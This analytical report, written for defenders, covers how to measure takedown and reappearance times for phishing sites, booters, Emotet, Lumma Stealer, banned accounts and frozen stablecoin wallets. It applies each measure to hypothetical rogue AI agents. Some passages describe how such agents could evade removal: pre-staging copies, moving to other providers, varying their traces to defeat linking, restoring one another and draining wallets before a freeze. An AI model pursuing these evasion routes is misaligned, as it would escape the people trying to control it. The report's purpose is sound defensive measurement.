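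The daily chance of removal fell as sites aged. Of the 43% that survived the first day, about a third were removed on the second. On the fitted curve, a site that had lasted a week had about a 16% chance of being removed on the eighth day. Sites on hosts that respond quickly are removed first, so those left after a week are mostly on hosts that respond slowly or not at all. The daily chance of removal could therefore fall even if no individual site became harder to remove.

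One free web host, alice.it in Italy, provided a natural experiment. Phishing sites began to appear there in April 2007, and for several weeks the company removed almost none of them. In early May nearly all of them vanished at once, and after that most new ones lasted about a day. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog where the Cambridge researchers discussed their results, offers several possible explanations for the initial delay. eBay, the company the sites mainly imitated, may not have known where to send complaints, or spam filters may have blocked them. The complaints may have been in the wrong language, or alice.it may have had no policy on phishing.

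Plotting the lifetimes of the alice.it sites by starting date would also be misleading. Of two sites that disappeared on May 6, one that started on April 15 lasted 21 days and one that started on April 29 lasted seven. Lifetimes would therefore seem to shrink steadily through April, as if the host were removing sites faster every week, when it was removing almost none. A plot of the hazard would show it staying near zero for weeks and then rising sharply.

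Moore and Clayton saw similar delays when a gang started using domain names ending in .hk and .cn. The blog post concludes that experience spreads through the industry one company at a time, so attackers who keep moving to new companies benefit from slower removal. Rogue agents could benefit in the same way for a while, perhaps even more, because hardly any abuse desk has handled a report about one. How a host handles its first case may be a poor guide to how it will handle later ones.

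### Newer figures

In *7 Days Later*, Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using data from April to September 2024. They checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports. The mean lifetime after detection was 54 hours, and the median was 5.5 hours.

Compared with 2007, the median had fallen by almost three-quarters but the mean by only about an eighth. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Lee and colleagues counted every address separately, while Moore and Clayton merged likely duplicates, and the 90-minute rule ended some lifetimes early. Still, both measured lifetimes from a report to a shared list and checked every half hour. It seems likely that the typical phishing site now disappears much faster, while a minority stay up almost as long as before.

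That minority may last even longer than the averages suggest. For eight of the ten most-imitated brands, the longest-lived site lasted between 29 and 32 days. These lifetimes may be so similar because the crawler followed each site for only a limited time. If so, they are minimums, and the true mean is above 54 hours.

Means and medians can rank the same groups in opposite orders. Sites that imitated the delivery company DHL had a median lifetime of 1.9 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for sites that imitated the phone company AT&T. But the DHL sites had a longer mean lifetime, 62 hours compared with 41, because the minority that didn't disappear quickly lasted unusually long.

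Lee and colleagues also compared sites by how often their appearance changed. Sites with one change had a median lifetime of 1.9 hours, and sites with more than 100 changes had a median of about 17 days. They conclude that changing appearance helps a site avoid detection. It may help, but this comparison can't show that, because the crawler checked sites every half hour and needed about 50 hours to record 100 changes. A site that disappeared sooner could never have joined the group with more than 100. A fairer test would take every site still running at 50 hours, sort them by how often they had changed by then, and compare how much longer they lasted. Studies of whether agents that keep changing their servers survive longer need the same precaution.

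Oest and colleagues tracked phishing attacks through victims' visits. Many phishing pages load images directly from the company they imitate, so the researchers could detect visits to those pages in the records of one large financial company. They analyzed 404,628 addresses between October 2018 and September 2019. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last.

However, when the researchers grouped addresses by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.55 days, and some ran for months. Attackers could lose one address and carry on at another on the same domain. Defenders face a similar choice when counting rogue agents' footholds. An agent that replaces its virtual machine every day under one cloud account looks short-lived if defenders count machines and long-lived if they count accounts.

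The next table compares the averages from these studies.

| Study | Data from | Clock starts | Clock ends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | 2007 | First report to PhishTank | Page gone or changed | 62 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | 2018–2019 | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | 21 hours |
| Lim and colleagues | 2021–2024 | Detection by a blocklist | Domain gone from the registry's files | 11.5 days |
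| Nosyk and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Appearance on a blocklist | Domain disabled | About 1 hour |
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | Appearance in an industry feed | Three failed checks | 54 hours |

Industry figures from 2026 show even faster takedowns, but in less detail. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* reports 1.2 million takedowns over the past year in the company's work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with more than half of phishing addresses removed within an hour. That puts the median below one hour, but it doesn't show when timing began or how long the remaining addresses stayed up. Netcraft also has an obvious interest in reporting fast takedowns.

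### Did faster removal reduce harm?

Removing an individual phishing site sooner almost certainly reduced the number of victims. Moore and Clayton used visitor statistics and lists of stolen details that careless attackers had left in public view to estimate that a site removed within a day of being reported claimed about 18 victims, with about eight more for each further day. These numbers are rough because only 20 sites had usable daily figures. The 2008 spam data also show that attackers kept using sites that defenders had failed to remove. Of the ordinary sites still up a week after detection, 35% were advertised in fresh spam before they went down.

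Much of the harm from a phishing site happens before defenders detect it, so even instant removal on detection would not prevent that harm. In the data that Oest and colleagues collected, defenders detected an attack almost nine hours after the first victim arrived, and by then the site had received about 63% of its victims.

It is much less clear whether faster removal reduced phishing as a whole, because attackers adapted. The rock-phish gang, which was behind about half of the reports in the 2007 study, used hijacked machines to pass visitors on to hidden servers. When a host cleaned up one machine, the gang's domain names pointed to another. The gang also added more machines on days when it lost more (correlation 0.74). Its domains lasted 95 hours on average, about 50% longer than ordinary phishing sites.

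The gang then introduced a system called fast flux, in which a domain points to a handful of machines for a short time and then to a different handful. The machines had a median lifetime of 18 hours, slightly shorter than that of an ordinary phishing site, but the domains had a median lifetime of 111 hours. A defender who timed only the machines would have overestimated how well takedowns were working.

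Attackers can also plan to need less time. In 2008, they sent 53% of the spam for ordinary sites and 85% of the spam for fast-flux sites on the first day of a campaign. Sites imitating delivery companies had median lifetimes of under two hours, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a fast and aggressive strategy, but quick removal would produce the same short lifetimes. In about two-thirds of the cases for which they analyzed causes, the domain name had stopped working. In another 27%, the page was missing, and the attacker may sometimes have deleted it. Only the hosts and registrars would know which sites were taken down, so their records need to include why a foothold ended as well as when.

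The best evidence that fast removal does not deter attackers comes from Nosyk and colleagues, who compared the number of phishing domains registered through different registrars and under different endings such as .com. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and restrictions on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. Removal speed made little difference, which they suggest is probably because a phishing site can steal enough passwords to be worthwhile in a short time. However, nearly all the registrars in the study were quick. Among those that received complaints from the researchers, the slowest had a median removal time of about four and a half hours. The result therefore shows that attackers don't much care whether a domain lasts one hour or four, but not whether they would care if it lasted an hour or a month.

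British figures are more encouraging but hard to interpret. ITPro's *NCSC neutralizes fewer cyber crime campaigns for first time in six years* reported that phishing attacks fell from 113,457 in 2021 to 77,471 in 2022, while their median availability fell from ten hours to seven. ITPro's earlier *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK* reported that the UK's share of visible phishing worldwide dropped from 5.3% in June 2016 to 3.1% in November 2017, after the takedown program began. Both results are what you would expect if takedowns discouraged attackers. But a country's share also falls when attackers move abroad, which would help Britain but barely change the worldwide total.

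How far this applies to rogue agents depends on how long an agent needs a server to achieve its goal. A phishing site can pay for itself in a few hours. If an agent has to earn a month's rent through freelance work, removing its server after two days would stop it. If it only needs to copy itself to another server, an hour might be enough, as it was in Palisade Research's experiment. Agents might also learn to make their copies first. In that case, cutting the time to takedown from two days to one would prevent far fewer new copies than a formula that assumes a constant rate of copying would predict.

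### What to publish

An organization that publishes a takedown time should say which event starts the clock, which event ends it, and how long it waits before treating an outage as permanent. Three kinds of figure cover most of what a reader needs. The median describes the typical case, and the age that the slowest tenth of footholds exceed describes the longest-lasting ones. The share still running at fixed ages, such as one day, seven days and 30 days, describes the steps in between and can be calculated before every foothold has gone.

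For the ten servers in the example, the median time to takedown is five days. The time for the slowest tenth can only be given as "more than ten days", because four of the ten were still running when observation ended. In a table, that entry is much better than a blank or a guess. The share of servers still running is 80% after one day and 50% after seven.

Mishcon de Reya's *UK's Active Cyber Defence programme shows value of aggressive takedowns* quotes an NCSC report that sites imitating the UK government stayed up for a median of 15 hours and that 60% were removed within 24 hours. Adding the share removed within seven days would show whether the other 40% lasted a day and a half or a month. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) plots full survival curves, by type of domain, for 13,249 web addresses used to spread malicious software.

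Different kinds of foothold need separate figures. In NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*, the median availability was one hour for cryptocurrency investment scams and 25.5 hours for mail servers. A combined median would change whenever the mix of the two changed, even if takedowns of each kind were as fast as before. The figures should also include hosts that ignore takedown requests. Netcraft's guide suggests a target of less than 24 hours to first outage "for compliant hosts and registrars". That is a reasonable target, but a statistic limited to those companies would probably miss the slowest removals.

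Monthly figures are also more informative when footholds are grouped by the month of discovery rather than the month of removal. If alice.it had grouped its phishing sites by the month of removal, April would have looked quiet and May terrible, although May was when the company started to do its job. Grouping by the month of discovery would have shown that nearly all of April's early sites were still running after seven days and that most of the sites found later in May were not. The drawback is that the figures take longer to complete. The one-day figure for footholds discovered in June is complete on July 1, but the 30-day figure isn't complete until July 30.

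## How can defenders tell that something removed has come back?

Finding out whether a removed agent is running again is harder than timing its takedown. The new server is usually at a different company and under a different name, and that company has no record of the old server, so someone has to connect the two. The best evidence on how often removed systems return comes from human criminals, whose sites and botnets have come back after anywhere from an hour to ten months.

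### What has to return

A new foothold counts as a reappearance only if it belongs to the same agents. Defenders need to be strict about "the same", because four different things can come back.

| What comes back | Example | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| The same foothold | An agent restores its files on a hijacked computer, using a password the owner forgot to change | The takedown is unfinished and its clock keeps running |
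| The same agent lineage | A copy holding the old agent's notes and keys starts on another company's server | Reappearance |
| The same operator | A criminal who has lost one agent launches a different one | New case, marked as the same operator |
| The same function | Unrelated agents break into the machines the old agent was using | New case |

An agent lineage is a running agent and every copy descended from it. Two agents can run the same model and belong to different lineages. A lineage can also continue when the model changes, as when Claude and GPT agents installed copies of Qwen in Palisade Research's experiment.

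Phishing pages often return to the same machine. Salam (2013), in *Netcraft removes phishing attacks in less than half the industry average time*, described pages that come back because the attacker still has access to the hijacked website and replaces whatever the owner deletes. If the owner shuts the attacker out and the attacker later gets in through a different flaw, that is a new foothold. Defenders often can't tell which has happened, so they need a cutoff. They might decide that a return to the same machine within seven days reopens the old takedown and a later return counts as a reappearance.

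The new foothold must also have come into use after the takedown. Suppose an agent is running on two servers and a hosting provider suspends one of them. The formula for the reproduction number, R, already counts the copy on the surviving server among those made while the first server was running, so calling it a replacement would count it twice.

If the agent switches to a spare that it had prepared but not used, that counts as a return. DDoS-for-hire sites, or booters, have done the same. For a few dollars a month, these sites flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. The FBI seized 15 of them in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one came back under a domain name that had been registered in June and left unused until the seizure. Three days after the seizure, the new domain was on a public list of the million most popular websites.

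### Moves and newcomers

Agents that return may go somewhere else. In May 2025, police and Microsoft took down much of the network behind Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that its developers rent out to other criminals. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the operators then cut back their use of Cloudflare, an American company that shields websites and hides where they are hosted, and turned to other providers, including data centers in Russia. Cloudflare's own records would therefore show the problem shrinking, even if the operators were as active as before.

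An agent removed from one provider may come back at another, which criminologists call displacement. This still counts as a reappearance, but only someone who can see activity at both providers will notice it. Records of reappearances should therefore say whether the agent came back at the same provider, at another provider or in another country, though this can be hard to tell when hosting companies change their names.

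After defenders remove an agent from a group of vulnerable machines, unrelated agents may take over the machines, which is different from the original agent coming back. The owners are no better off, but the takedown did get rid of the original, and searching for its wallets and backups would do nothing about the new agents. Fixing the vulnerabilities would keep out both the original and the newcomers.

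### Three measures and a waiting problem

Suppose defenders take down 100 footholds and find that, within 90 days, the agent has replaced 30 of them with one new foothold each and ten with four each. The share returned within 90 days is 40%, but the 70 new footholds amount to 0.7 replacements per takedown, which is the figure used in the formula for R. The third measure, the median reappearance interval, shows how quickly agents recover.

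Defenders can calculate the share of removed items that return within 7, 30 and 90 days, but they should keep checking old cases after that. DanaBot, a program that steals financial details, returned about six months after an international operation dismantled it in May 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025). Defenders who stopped checking at 90 days would have missed its return.

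Recent takedowns cause a different problem, because the agents have had little time to return. Suppose that on July 1 defenders review 100 takedowns, each of a different agent. Sixty are more than 30 days old, and 24 of the agents removed in them returned within 30 days. The other 40 happened in the last five days of June, and four of those agents have returned so far. Counting all 100 takedowns gives a return rate of 28%, but 36 of the agents counted as not returning have had at most five days to do so. Counting only the 60 older takedowns, which have a full 30 days of records, gives a rate of 40%.

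The 36 cases are censored observations, like servers that are still running when a study of takedown times ends. The survival curve handles them the same way, except that the event it tracks is return instead of removal. Treating them as permanent removals distorts the return rate most when defenders are busiest. A wave of takedowns fills the records with recent cases that have had little time to return, so the crude return rate drops even if agents are coming back as often as before.

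### What ties a new foothold to an old one

Good linking evidence is something that unrelated agents would be unlikely to share and that the agent would find costly to change.

| Evidence | Would unrelated agents share it? | Could the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A private key or login that only the old agent held | Rarely, unless someone stole or sold it | Yes, but it would lose whatever the key opens |
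| Saved notes that continue the old task | Rarely | Only by giving up its memory |
| Payment from the same wallet | Sometimes, if they use the same payment service | Yes, by moving the money first |
| Code and settings | Often, if the code is public | Yes, by rewriting them |
| Names of accounts and domains | Sometimes, by imitation | Yes |
| Phrasing | Often, if they run the same model | Yes |
| Timing | Often | Yes, by waiting |

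In the 2018 case, the researchers had accounts on the seized site, and their old login details worked on the new one. Whoever ran the new site must have had the old customer records, which is about the strongest evidence defenders can get that a site has come back. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a later series of seizures and found that returning operators erased their logs for safety and required customers to register again, so this check no longer worked.

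Code can be good evidence that human criminals have returned, because they tend to reuse what works. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* showed that Lumma samples from October 2025 still sent the same basic information to their control servers, including an identifier for the customer and campaign. The developers had renamed the fields but kept the structure. An agent that writes software well could change much more of its code every time it moved.

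Defenders can mistake impostors or leftover equipment for a return. Lumma's customers encountered several fraudulent Telegram accounts posing as its official channels, and an analyst who trusted names could have counted those as Lumma's return. After police took down the Emotet botnet in January 2021, some Emotet emails kept arriving for weeks, but *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) attributes them to leftover parts of the inactive network.

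Defenders can reasonably link a new foothold to a removed agent if the foothold has something that only that agent could have held, or if two independent weaker signs both suggest a link. Matching code and matching account names would count as one sign if both came from the same public template. Defenders could publish the strong and weak links separately, so readers can see how much of a trend depends on the weak ones.

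### What happens when the links fail

Even a careful rule misses some returns and counts others that didn't happen. Suppose that after 100 takedowns, 40 agents return, each with one replacement. Analysts link 60% of these to the old case, which gives 24 correct links. They also wrongly link newcomers to 5% of the other 60 cases, which adds three, so the record shows 27 returns instead of 40.

Now suppose the agents start to vary their traces, so that analysts catch only 30% of returns. The analysts make 12 correct links and the same three wrong ones, so they record 15 returns. Recorded returns have fallen by almost half, although just as many agents are coming back.

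An error of this size can reverse the conclusion about whether the population is growing. In the earlier worked example, the copies that a foothold made while running contributed 0.7 to R. Adding the true 0.4 replacements per takedown gives 1.1, so the population grows. Using the first record instead gives 0.97, and using the second gives 0.85, so the population would appear to be shrinking in both cases.

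If defenders know how often their links fail, they can correct for it, much as epidemiologists correct for an imperfect medical test:

true share = (recorded share − false-link rate) / (catch rate − false-link rate)

For the first record, this is (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 40%, which is correct. If defenders apply the same rates to the second record without realizing that their catch rate has dropped, they get 18%. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the latest estimate of the catch rate. Defenders can estimate the catch rate when they seize a server intact. Its files may show where the agent went next, and defenders can check how many of those moves they had already linked to the agent. They could also run authorized test agents, remove them, let them set up again, and count how many returns analysts recognize without being told.

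Counting apparent newcomers is a rougher way to check whether a drop in recorded returns is real. Every return that analysts miss looks like a new agent. In the example, missed returns rise from 16 to 28, so the drop of 12 in recorded returns comes with 12 extra "newcomers". If agents had really stopped returning, there would be no such rise. But the count can also rise because real newcomers replace what was removed, as they did after the booter seizures.

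False links matter most when few agents come back. If only four in 100 did, the same error rates would produce two or three correct links and about five false ones.

### DDoS-for-hire sites

Vu and colleagues tracked the best-documented returns, which followed two waves of seizures by the FBI and its partners on December 14, 2022 and May 5, 2023. The researchers helped police monitor the market beforehand and hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites. They measured each service's return time from the seizure until its new site first worked.

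| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return, among those that did | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean time to return, among those that did | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| New domains per domain seized | 0.63 (31 for 49) | 0.85 (11 for 13) |

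The median time to return means little without the share of services that returned, because it leaves out every service that never came back. The median more than doubled in the second wave, which on its own would suggest that the second wave went better. But if the 23 services from the first wave that never came back are included as censored observations, that wave's median becomes the time of the 24th return out of 25, which is close to the slowest on record.

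The second wave wasn't necessarily a failure either. Nine of its 11 services had already lost a site in December and come back, so police were mostly dealing with the operators who were least willing to quit. These operators also seem to have been better prepared. They usually had a site running within two hours of registering a new domain, though the numbers are too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

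Linking these sites was unusually easy because booters need customers and so announce their new addresses on Telegram, a messaging service. A rogue agent with no customers would have no reason to do this. Even without the announcements, an analyst could have caught 19 of the 25 services that returned in the first wave (76%) by searching for similar names, because those 19 changed only the ending of their address, such as .com.

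The new domains from the first wave attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Counting reappearances gives a site that has lost most of its customers the same weight as one that has fully recovered, so it helps to record size as well. For rogue agents, size might mean the computing power behind each new foothold.

Worldwide attack volume fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks, and the second wave made little difference. The season may explain part of the first drop, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Two large services that accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported survived both waves, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* attributes the recovery to a scattering of smaller services. If police had tracked only the 48 services they seized, they would have seen about half of them disappear and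 the rest lose most of their visitors, and would have missed the recovery in the wider market. The campaign has continued, and police seized another 53 domains in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Emotet

Emotet was a botnet that spread through spam and installed other criminals' software on the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They used that control to uninstall the malware from infected computers on April 25. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown.

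The date of a return depends on what defenders measure. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* dates the reemergence to November 14, 2021, and Duncan saw signs of new activity the next day. But Emotet did not begin gathering infected computers in earnest until January 2022. The control servers had been back for weeks by then, so an analyst counting servers would report a much shorter reappearance interval than one counting infected computers.

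The new botnet was also much smaller. Black Lotus Labs counted about 130,000 infected computers in the months after the return, compared with more than 1.6 million devices before the takedown. The number of control servers had recovered further. Security Affairs quoted figures of roughly 200 in about four months, compared with more than 300 in May 2019 alone.

Emotet's long absence is weaker evidence of a successful takedown than it appears. Sophos pointed out that the gang had also gone quiet from February to July 2020, without a takedown. To judge whether a takedown caused a group's silence, defenders need to know how long that group normally goes quiet on its own.

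Another botnet, TrickBot, made it easier for Emotet to return. Several companies had taken down 94% of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point still found more than 140,000 TrickBot victims over the next 11 months. TrickBot then began installing Emotet. Clearing every computer that Emotet had infected could not prevent this, because TrickBot could install it through computers that it had infected itself. Rogue agents that cooperated could restore one another in the same way.

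### Lumma Stealer

The takedown of Lumma began with what looks like a clear case of reappearance. On May 19, 2025, the US Justice Department seized two domains that Lumma's customers used to log in. The next day the operators told customers about three new ones, which the government seized on May 21. The reappearance interval was about a day, with 1.5 replacements per domain seized. At the same time, Microsoft and its partners seized, suspended or blocked about 2,300 other domains, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*.

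Much of Lumma's activity after the takedown came from parts that had survived it. Check Point found that control servers registered in Russia had never gone down. Lumma's developer said that police could not physically reach the main server, so they broke in remotely and erased it and its backups. The developer's team later claimed to have regained access. If they did, the takedown of that server would count as unfinished under the definitions used here.

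Sales of stolen data suggested that Lumma recovered quickly after the takedown. One automated seller offered 95 sets of data from infected computers two days after the takedown and 406 by May 29. Some of that data could have been stolen before the takedown, but a second marketplace was selling data stolen after it. By July, Lumma was again targeting its usual number of Trend Micro customers.

A bigger decline, unrelated to police action, came in September. Someone, possibly a competitor, published the names, passport numbers and bank details of five people said to run Lumma, and its Telegram accounts were reportedly stolen. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* reports that activity fell sharply and customers moved to rival programs, mainly Vidar and StealC. As recently as August, Recorded Future (2025) had seen no sign of customers leaving.

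Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity rising again from the week of October 20, and Paganini (2026), in *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption*, reported another surge in February. In June 2026, police took down the servers of StealC, one of the programs that had gained Lumma's customers, and in November they removed more than 100 servers from the rebuilt network, according to Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*.

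### Why some takedowns lasted, and whether agents are different

Arrests and the fear of arrest seem to have kept some booters away. Police arrested seven people around the first wave, far fewer than the 23 services that never returned. Two operators openly gave up and the others left quietly. One Telegram message called the income risky and unsustainable and linked to the FBI's announcement. By contrast, the November operation against StealC involved no arrests, and Lumma's developer claimed that nobody connected with that program had been arrested.

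Police can arrest a criminal who runs agents or a person who rents servers for them, but a self-sustaining agent might have no such person behind it. The nearest equivalent to an arrest would be removing every copy that could start again, which is much harder. Human criminals also get bored or find other work, while an agent would keep trying for as long as its instructions and resources allowed.

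Control over infrastructure is more promising. Emotet's infected computers accepted commands from its servers, so police who held the servers could tell them to remove the malware. If rogue agents took instructions from a shared server, or trusted any message signed with a particular key, defenders who seized the server or key could order the agents to stop. This wouldn't work on agents that act independently. Seizing passwords and payment keys can make rebuilding harder, but an agent can keep copies of them, so defenders would have to cancel the passwords or move the money before another copy of the agent used them. Restricting access to money may not be enough on its own, since StealC was rebuilt within five months of the June operation against it and other malware, in which investigators restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency.

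Loss of trust hurt both Lumma and the booters, because their customers could go elsewhere. In the first wave of the booter campaign, Britain's National Crime Agency added to the distrust by running fake booters that warned anyone who signed up. An earlier effort tried to reduce demand directly, through search advertisements warning people that booter attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, *Booting the booters* found that the advertisements stopped growth in attacks on British targets for about six months, at a cost of a few thousand pounds. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

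Agents that sell work or stolen data would be open to the same pressure, but agents that only use hijacked computers would not. Decoys might still be useful against them. A deliberately vulnerable server could attract a returning agent and record the keys and files it brought, giving defenders the evidence they lack to link it to its earlier appearance.

Rebuilding also exposes whoever does it. After the second StealC operation, Carsten Meywirth of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office said that anyone who rebuilds after police action "leaves new leads that we will pursue". Investigators had traced the new network to a hosting company that the FBI seized in October. A rogue agent would face the same risk each time it rented a server or broke into a new machine, if the company involved kept the records and someone compared them with the old case.

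## What does survival mean for an account or a wallet?

Time to takedown is a good measure for a rented server, which stops working when the host disconnects it and costs money to replace. It works less well for accounts and wallets, where what the agent lost matters more than how long the account or wallet lasted. A platform can close an account in one step, but the agent may open another within minutes. Nobody can remove a wallet whose keys the agent holds, though a company can sometimes make the money in it useless.

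### Accounts that are cheap to replace

Suppose an agent uses one email account at a time. The platform closes each account 48 hours after it opens, and the agent takes ten minutes to replace it. The agent then has a working account 99.7% of the time. If the platform closes accounts after 24 hours instead, the figure is still 99.3%. If it still closes them after 48 hours but makes registration so awkward that a new account takes two days to set up, the figure drops to 50%.

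An agent with spare accounts would not lose even the ten minutes, but it would still use up accounts and have to pay for them. Dividing the cost of a new account by the number of days it lasts gives the cost of a day's access. With invented prices:

| Cost of a new account | If accounts last two days | If accounts last half a day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.25 a day | $1 a day |
| $20 | $10 a day | $40 a day |

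Closing accounts four times as fast makes access four times as expensive, but access is still cheap if each account costs almost nothing. Faster bans hurt much more when accounts are expensive. The phishers that Nosyk and colleagues studied also seemed to care more about cheap, easy registration than about avoiding quick removal.

The cost of a new account depends on what the platform requires at registration. If it sends a code by text message, the agent needs a phone number, which it can rent. Payment cards and identity documents are harder to supply repeatedly, because the platform can refuse any it has already banned. Defenders could track the cost by recording what sellers of ready-made accounts charge, or by having authorized testers register accounts and add up what they spend. A rising price would suggest that defenders are gaining, although prices also rise when more buyers want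 accounts. The measure would also miss an agent that steals accounts instead of opening new ones.

Platforms could also publish a repeat registration rate, such as the share of banned users who have a new working account within a week. Like any reappearance rate, it would fall if banned users became better at hiding. Measuring the price of an account doesn't require linking new accounts to old ones, so the price is a useful check.

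AI companies' threat reports contain little information about how long accounts last before a ban. OpenAI's October 2025 report counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 but didn't include how long their accounts had lasted. Google's 2025 reports on the misuse of its Gemini models describe the groups involved and the company's action against them, but don't give ban times. Meta publishes quarterly counts of the fake accounts it removes and the share it found before users reported them. Anthropic came closest to giving a time in November 2025, when it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it identified them. The ten days cover the whole investigation, so each account may have lasted only minutes after Anthropic identified it.

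Even exact ban times could mislead. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who registered with temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation. A ban after that conversation took nothing from the developer, just as freezing an empty wallet takes nothing from its owner.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether issues the largest, USDT, and Circle issues USDC. Each token is an entry in a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. Both issuers built a blacklist into their programs. Once an issuer adds a wallet's address to its blacklist, that address can no longer send the issuer's tokens. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer and no such list.

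A freeze starts with a report. A theft victim, a police force or a tracing company tells the issuer which address holds the money.

The issuer then decides whether to act, and Tether and Circle do this very differently. According to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, Tether's terms allow a freeze whenever the company considers it prudent, and it sometimes acts without a court order. According to Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), Circle freezes funds only when an authority legally compels it to. By October 2025, Tether had blacklisted 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion, compared with Circle's 372 addresses holding $109 million. The size of the currencies explains only a small part of that gap. Kubinec (2026), in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*, put the total value of Tether's USDT at $185 billion and Circle's USDC at $78 billion.

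Circle has a serious argument for its caution. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing customers' money at a private company's discretion would create a "moral quandary", as Kubinec reported. A Texas firm is suing Tether for freezing $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police, and says nobody followed the proper legal procedure. A company that is willing to act without a court order may still be slow. The journalists' consortium ICIJ found that wallets belonging to Huione, a Cambodian group accused of laundering money, kept moving huge sums of Tether's USDT while US authorities were cutting the group off from the American financial system.

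Finally, the issuer sends a transaction that adds the address to the blacklist. Circle can do this in one transaction. At Tether, one signatory submits the freeze and others have to approve it before it takes effect. The submission is visible on the blockchain, so it can warn the wallet's owner. Tether has acknowledged the delay and defends it as a way to prevent one person from freezing funds alone.

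Even a fully approved freeze takes effect only once it is added to a block of transactions. On Ethereum, the blockchain where both issuers have their largest supplies, the operators who assemble each block usually favor the transactions that pay the highest fees. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, describe a freeze that had been waiting for 22 minutes when the wallet's owner submitted a transfer with a much higher fee. The transfer moved 100,000 USDT within ten seconds, while the freeze took more than three hours to go through.

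### Time to freeze and time to drain

Time to freeze is measured from the discovery of a wallet until the blacklist entry takes effect. Time to drain is measured from discovery until the owner has moved the balance elsewhere. If the owner drains the wallet first, the issuer freezes an empty address.

Documented delays range from minutes to days. Most of the figures for Circle come from ZachXBT, a pseudonymous blockchain investigator who has persistently criticized the company. Index.vn reports that he has listed 15 cases involving more than $420 million in which Circle froze stolen money late or not at all.

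| Case | Delay | Money moved or left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tether's two-step freezes on Ethereum, to August 2025 | Median of 5.3 hours between steps | $73.7 million moved |
| Binance theft, October 2026 (Tether) | 37 minutes on Ethereum | $786 million in stablecoins moved before the freezes |
| Bybit theft (Circle) | More than 24 hours | No figure |
| Drift theft, April 2026 (Circle) | No freeze during six hours of transfers | 232 million USDC moved |
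| SwapNet theft, January 2026 (Circle) | Two days, during which Circle refused requests | About 3 million USDC exposed |

Wu and colleagues measured the two-step delay, and DL News reported ZachXBT's complaint about the Bybit case, in which Tether had acted within hours. The delays are not all measured from the same event. The 5.3 hours start at Tether's first signature, so they leave out the whole decision, while the 37 minutes start when the stolen tokens reached the thieves' wallet.

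Unchained quotes a researcher who found that the Drift thieves held USDC for one to three hours before converting it, so a freeze as fast as Tether's in the Binance case could have caught much of it. Other thefts leave less time. According to ForkLog, Circle had 30 to 45 minutes to freeze $45 million stolen from a service called Nomad in 2022.

The date of an official order is a poor starting point for measuring takedown time. BlockSec's *Following the Frozen* (2025) examined 76 USDT addresses named in Israeli seizure orders. Tether froze addresses an average of 2.1 days after an order appeared. That average excludes 17 addresses that Tether had frozen an average of 28 days before the order, so someone had clearly identified those wallets well before the order was public.

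Thieves don't always move stolen money quickly. After the KelpDAO theft, the first transfer came within two minutes and the last about two hours later, according to Global Ledger. But about $71 million in ether then sat on the Arbitrum network for two days, until its Security Council moved it into a frozen wallet. This was an exceptional use of power over a coin that no issuer can freeze. A rogue agent could move money more consistently than these thieves, since a short script can empty a wallet whenever money arrives.

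Wu and colleagues found only nine USDT outflows that ended within about four minutes of a freeze, though they were large, with a median of $3.8 million. Owners moved far more money earlier, about $1.55 billion in USDT between roughly a day and 88 days before a freeze, which is more than the $1.41 billion that Tether caught. The paper treats these outflows as evasion, but some may have been ordinary spending by people who didn't know a freeze was coming. Money that passed through several blacklisted wallets may also be counted more than once. Either way, completing the final transaction an hour sooner would have stopped little of this money from leaving.

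### The share of the balance caught

A better measure than time to freeze is the share of the balance still present when the freeze takes effect. Suppose defenders discover three wallets:

| Wallet | Balance at discovery | Time to freeze | Balance when frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 1 hour | $0 |
| B | $6,000 | 4 hours | $5,400 |
| C | $4,000 | 3 days | $4,000 |

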